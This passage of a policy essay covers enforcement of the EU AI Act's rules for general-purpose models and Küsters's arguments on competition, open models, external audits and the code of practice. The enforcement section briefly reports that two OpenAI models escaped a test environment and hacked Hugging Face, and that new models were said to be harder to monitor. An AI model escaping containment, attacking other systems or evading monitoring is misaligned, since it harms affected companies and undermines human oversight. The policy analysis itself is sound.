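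One reason to wait before raising the threshold is that companies plan training runs long in advance and need to know which rules will apply. Another is that a provider whose model is no longer near the frontier can already ask for an exception. But that procedure was designed for unusual cases, and if tens of providers use it, the Commission will have to examine tens of sets of test results. A higher threshold would save providers and the Commission this work. It would also exempt from the stricter rules some models that are as capable as those the negotiators had in mind in 2023, so the Commission would need to be willing to designate the dangerous ones individually.

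### Enforcement since August 2026

The rules became enforceable on 2 August 2026, as Euronews' *EU rules on AI models become enforceable. What's going to change?* (2026) reported. The Commission can now demand information, evaluate models, order providers to reduce risks, and have models withdrawn from the market. It can also fine providers up to 3 per cent of worldwide annual turnover or 15 million euros, whichever is higher.

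The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026), adopted two weeks earlier, sets out the details. Evaluators may ask for a model's weights and source code, and for the same access as the provider's own employees. They can have the provider switch off logging so that it cannot track their tests. In urgent cases, the Commission can keep a model off the market before it opens formal proceedings. Companies that build on a model can also report its provider through the Commission's *Complaints channel for downstream providers using general-purpose AI models* (2026).

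These are much stronger powers than anything in the non-paper, but few people are available to use them. *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026) put the evaluation unit's staff at 36, days after OpenAI confirmed that two of its models had escaped from a test environment and hacked the AI company Hugging Face. In *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations for providers*, the European Commission describes "technical compliance dialogues" as its first choice and reserves its formal powers for cases in which they are not enough. It adds that most providers of the most advanced models have signed the code of practice.

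*The EU AI Act Newsletter #112* (Uuk, 2026) reported that by early October the Commission was facing criticism over the pace and resources of enforcement. In November the Commission asked OpenAI and Anthropic for more details about recent safety incidents, according to *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026). It wanted to know how many there had been, where they had affected the EU and what the companies had changed in response. It also asked about reports that new models were becoming harder to monitor.

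The same issue summarises an open letter in which three civil society organisations, two members of the European Parliament and several researchers urged EU leaders to back full enforcement, including fines and removal from the market if necessary. They pointed out that the strictest duties depend on what providers declare about themselves, and asked the EU to build the capacity to check those declarations, including the figures for training compute.

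## Küsters's assessment of the compromise

Küsters's earliest known reaction to the December 2023 deal is *Weniger KI-Risiken durch mehr Wettbewerb*, a paper of 25 January 2024 written with the economist Henning Vöpel, who sits on cep's board. Küsters and Vöpel (2024) ask the EU to put the AI Act into effect as quickly as possible. They also argue that regulation alone can only be a second-best solution and that competition policy could achieve much of the risk reduction.

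They describe the Act in one sentence as a law that bans the most dangerous uses of AI and sets testing and reporting duties for less risky ones. They do not discuss the two tiers, the compute threshold or the codes of practice. Their only comment on the November 2023 dispute is that France and Germany did not want to hinder Mistral and Aleph Alpha. But for a market controlled by a few companies, they recommend a "strict" AI Act, support for open models and external audits. This supports binding rules more clearly than anything Küsters is known to have written before the deal.

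Economists call a solution second-best if it is the best one available when something rules out the ideal. Küsters and Vöpel see several obstacles to ideal regulation. AI develops very fast, learning systems can change over time, and people can use them for almost anything, so durable rules are hard to write and enforce. A specialised law like the AI Act may soon be out of date. Licences for AI developers might reduce extreme risks, but they would also protect the leading companies from new rivals.

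### Why a few companies might be careless

Training a foundation model is expensive, but serving one more customer costs little, so developers with many customers have lower costs per user. New competitors also need scarce chips, data and specialists. Several promising start-ups had already tied themselves to large technology companies. Microsoft, for example, had invested more than 13 billion dollars in OpenAI. Küsters and Vöpel saw an oligopoly forming, in which a handful of companies would share most of the market.

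*Less AI risk through more competition*, as cep titled the paper in its English announcement, argues that companies in this position think less about their customers than about winning the whole market and then defending it. This leads to a "rat race" in which they together spend more than they can win and leave society with some of the costs. In the announcement, cep explained that in an oligopoly "speed often takes precedence over thoroughness".

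Küsters and Vöpel also blame pressure from investors. Microsoft built ChatGPT into its search engine Bing early, which then produced errors and bizarre answers. Google rushed out its chatbot Bard, which made a factual mistake in its first public demonstration, and Google's parent company lost about 100 billion dollars in market value in one day. But the Bard case also suggests that investors can discourage carelessness when they can see the mistakes, since few regulators could punish a company so quickly.

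The authors' remedy relies on a "signalling" model from game theory. If customers cannot tell careful developers from careless ones, the careful ones earn nothing for their extra effort. If a careful developer can credibly show the difference, customers can choose it, and careless developers lose business. For this to work, customers need real alternatives and enough knowledge to judge them, which is the "digital maturity" Küsters had called for a year earlier. Competition would then protect users in ways that regulators could achieve only at very high cost.

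Governments also compete with one another. A country with leading AI companies gains from light rules, while a country without any loses little by being strict with foreign ones. The authors argue that if one government refuses to regulate, others do best by refusing too, and everyone ends up worse off. To prevent this, they want international agreements such as those of the G7 and the British AI safety summit, which China attended. They hope the EU can use the size of its market to spread the AI Act's principles abroad.

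The paper leaves unclear where the EU fits into this. Küsters and Vöpel count it among the jurisdictions with no providers of their own, which would favour strict rules, but on the same page they call Mistral and Aleph Alpha promising national champions, which would favour light ones. The governments had disagreed about much the same question in November 2023.

### Would more rivals make AI safer?

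More competition could also make the race worse. A developer with a two-year lead can delay a release for six months of testing much more easily than one whose rivals are a month behind.

Küsters and Vöpel partly accept this. They think existential risks, such as an AI that escapes human control, are lower under a monopoly or among many small competitors and highest in between. This resembles the "inverted U" in innovation research, the finding that companies innovate most in markets between monopoly and perfect competition.

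If they are right, adding a few rivals to a concentrated market could increase the risk before reducing it. They do not say how many rivals would be enough, and the high fixed costs they describe make a market of many small developers unlikely, at least for the most advanced models. Their argument is also in tension with their promise that more competition would bring both safety and innovation, because if innovation and risk peak at the same market structure, moving away from it reduces both.

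For the link between competition and innovation, they cite a study by Watzinger and colleagues of a 1956 American antitrust case. The telephone monopolist Bell had to license its existing patents free of charge, and innovation increased. This is good evidence that antitrust enforcement can help innovation even in a field with large economies of scale, but it does not show that the resulting technology was safer.

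Küsters and Vöpel have a better reply when they distinguish between two kinds of competition. Companies can try to drive each other out of the market, or they can try to offer a better product, and informed users would choose the safer one. This is plausible for faults that hurt the users themselves, such as false legal advice or leaked data, but less so for harm to other people. A criminal who wants help with malware will not choose the safer model, and the developer's other customers may never notice the damage. Liability could make the developer pay for it. Küsters and Vöpel call for "clearer liability" in their summary but do not explain who should be liable for what.

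Küsters was more cautious two months later. He and Matthias Kullas, cep's head of competition policy, answered a Commission consultation with the paper *Competition in Generative Artificial Intelligence* (Küsters and Kullas 2024). They repeat that regulation is second-best but concede that competition might speed up AI development until it outpaces laws such as the AI Act. They ask whether more competitive pressure would lead to safer models and leave the answer to further research.

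Küsters and Kullas call foundation models a "winner-takes-most" market because most users want the best model available. OpenAI's GPT-4 held the top two places on Chatbot Arena, a ranking based on users' votes, although Google's Bard was close behind. They expected OpenAI to keep winning in the short and medium term but thought competition might increase later. They see the AI Act's need for new foundation model rules late in the negotiations as a sign that legislation struggles to keep up, and want more agile enforcement of competition law alongside it.

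By May 2024, Küsters was criticizing the Commission for limiting itself to reducing risks instead of seizing opportunities, according to cep's summary of *Anticipating AI Instead of Preventing It* (Küsters, 2024). He wanted the EU to experiment with policies and improve them step by step, as programmers do with software. This is easier with a code of practice than with a law.

### Open models

Küsters and Vöpel want international rules to favour models with widely available weights and known training data over closed ones. Open models would weaken the dominant companies and let outside researchers look for faults. In a Verfassungsblog article (2023) published five days after the deal, Hacker agreed that open models counteract monopolies, but warned of serious risks to public safety once they are powerful enough. The developer of a closed model can still block a dangerous user or withdraw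 the model, unlike the developer of an open one.

The January paper does not answer this objection. It proposes international open-source standards, which might stop a dangerous model from being released, but does not say what the standards should require.

The March paper at least offers some evidence on misuse. Küsters and Kullas cite Zilong Lin and colleagues, who examined more than 200 malicious services that criminals sold online, most of which offered to write malware. The services relied most often on OpenAI's closed models GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, so closed access had evidently not kept criminals out. Küsters and Kullas instead conclude that the finding casts doubt on the claim that open models help to reduce misuse, but this does not really follow. More usefully, they suggest that the services relied on OpenAI's models because these were probably the most effective available. If so, criminals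 would have good reason to switch to open models once those caught up, and no provider could then cut them off.

### The drafts of the code of practice

The code of practice gave Küsters a chance to influence the rules directly. cep belonged to the working group on systemic risks, and he commented on all three drafts. In *Towards Robust AI Governance in Europe*, Küsters (2024) considered the first draft a solid basis. He wanted developers to assess risks throughout a model's life, open-source providers to have fewer reporting duties, and the list of risks to include effects that cascade from one system to another, a concern from his December 2022 paper. cep's summary of Küsters (2025), *Next Steps in Addressing Systemic AI Risk*, calls the second draft "a significant improvement", despite some ambiguous language.

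The chairs of the working groups released the *Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) on 11 March and invited comments until 30 March. Küsters objected in *Feedback on the Third Draft of the GPAI CoP* that the draft largely codified what big American technology companies were already doing. cep went further and warned of "a meaningless document that merely legitimizes existing practices". The law firm Heuking (2025) reports that some civil society organisations also feared the influence of these companies.

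cep's warning seems exaggerated. Writing down existing practice has some value, because a company can quietly abandon a safety test that nobody requires. But Küsters was right that such a code does little about risks the companies have so far ignored. He also made five specific criticisms, and the final code, which the Commission published on 10 July 2025, dealt with some of them better than others.

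According to cep's summary of his response, Küsters said the third draft of the GPAI Code of Practice had watered down the list of systemic risks. The second draft, which he had welcomed, had already separated the main risks from others that providers only had to consider. The Center for Democracy and Technology, a digital rights organisation, objected in *Third Draft of the GPAI Code of Practice Misses the Mark* (2025) that risks to fundamental rights were now optional. It cited research finding that larger models can be more prejudiced against speakers of African-American English even though they understand the dialect better. Because this risk can grow with a model's size, it belongs in rules for the largest models.

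The final code still names only four risks that every provider of a model with systemic risk must assess: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. Providers must also look for other systemic risks, including risks to fundamental rights, and assess any they find. This is better than an optional list, but it lets the provider decide whether discrimination by its model, for example, is serious enough to count as a systemic risk.

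**External audits.** Küsters saw the reduced role for outside evaluators as an advantage for dominant companies, which can carry out internal audits more easily. But smaller developers may struggle to pay for external audits, so the change could help or harm competition. His argument is stronger on safety, since a company has an interest in passing its own tests. The Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research organisation, also thought the code had lost some of its safeguards since the first draft. But it found that it was now harder for providers to avoid external assessment than under the previous draft.

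The final code requires independent external evaluation unless the model is at least as safe as one that has already been through the process, or the provider has searched for qualified evaluators and found none. The second exception could matter for some time, because few organisations can test the most advanced models.

Küsters feared that without explicit protection for employees who blow the whistle, important information about risks would emerge too late. He gained little on this point, because the final code mentions a whistleblower policy and a ban on retaliation only as signs of a healthy risk culture. The AI Act provides some protection by extending the EU's whistleblower directive to people who report breaches of the Act. An employee worried about a risk that breaks no rule may still be unprotected.

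According to cep, the third draft had replaced regular reassessments with ad hoc ones. Küsters considered regular checks "crucial" because risks can arise unexpectedly. The final code comes close to what he wanted. Providers must review their safety framework at least once a year and update the AI Office on their most capable models at least every six months. They can skip the six-month update if the model has not changed. This exception fits poorly with Küsters's example of the card fraud software, where the customers had changed but the software had not. However, a serious incident or a major change in how people use the model also requires an update.

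A start-up that fine-tunes someone else's model could not tell from the draft when it would become fully responsible as a provider, so Küsters called for thresholds. The appliedAI Institute for Europe's *Toward a Code of Practice for GPAI Models that supports Downstream providers* shows that another organisation close to start-ups was waiting for the same rules. In *Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice published* (2025), the European Commission promised separate guidance. The guidelines of July 2025 then set a one-third threshold, the kind of rule Küsters had called for.

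The threshold determines who counts as a provider under the Act, but not who must pay when an adapted model causes damage. The Commission proposed an AI liability directive in 2022, but announced in its 2025 work programme that it would withdraw the proposal. This was probably a bigger setback for Küsters and Vöpel's January 2024 argument than anything in the code, since they had relied on clearer liability as well as competition.

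### More competition between models, but not for chips

In *Competition at Risk in Generative AI Markets* (January 2026), Küsters and Kullas revisited their forecasts of March 2024. They had expected OpenAI's dominance to largely persist, but now admit that foundation models have become "notably more competitive than we anticipated". Anthropic's Claude had 42 per cent of the market for coding tools, twice OpenAI's share. The Chinese company DeepSeek had released a strong open model at a fraction of the usual cost, and on some benchmarks the gap between open and closed models had shrunk from 8 per cent to 1.7 per cent within a year.

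They do not think competition is secure. They cite Nagle and Yue, who found that closed models accounted for 80 per cent of usage on the platform OpenRouter, even though they cost six times as much on average as open models. Users often chose closed models even when an open one was cheaper and better. This counts against the signalling argument of 2024, because customers who overlook differences in price and performance are unlikely to notice which developer tests more carefully.

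Computing power remains the main bottleneck. Nvidia had between 80 and 92 per cent of the market for AI chips, depending on the measure, and Amazon, Microsoft and Google together had 63 per cent of the cloud market. Developers who want to leave Nvidia must rewrite much of their software, and only the richest companies can secure enough electricity for the largest data centres. Küsters and Kullas argue that competition between models depends on access to chips and cloud services, which a few companies increasingly control. They therefore reject the view that lively competition between models makes intervention unnecessary.

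They regard the AI Act as a useful complement to competition law, but worry that documentation and audits will burden smaller companies. They also criticise the Commission's plan to tie the deadlines for high-risk systems to unfinished standards, because it left companies uncertain about when the rules would apply. Under one of their proposals, providers of models in the upper tier, those with systemic risk, would undergo an annual assessment of market concentration, and worrying results would allow the Commission's competition department to open an inquiry.

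The update weakens the 2024 argument in one respect, because the market for models did not remain dominated by one company. Küsters and Kullas could also have used the update to test whether competition makes AI safer, but they do not. A handful of rich companies racing each other is still an oligopoly, and according to the inverted U of January 2024, risk is highest in an oligopoly. By that reasoning, the competition they welcome may have made AI more dangerous than when GPT-4 was well ahead.

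Cheaper training also makes the Act's compute threshold less reliable. DeepSeek's V3, the basis for its best-known model, cost only 5.6 million dollars to train, according to Küsters and Kullas. It uses about 37 billion parameters for each token and was trained on 14.8 trillion tokens, so its training took roughly 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP, a third of the threshold for systemic risk. This is good evidence for the January 2024 claim that a specialised law can quickly become outdated, although Küsters and Kullas do not use it that way. It is much weaker evidence for relying on competition instead, because a new competitor produced this powerful model below the threshold and released its weights for anyone to download.
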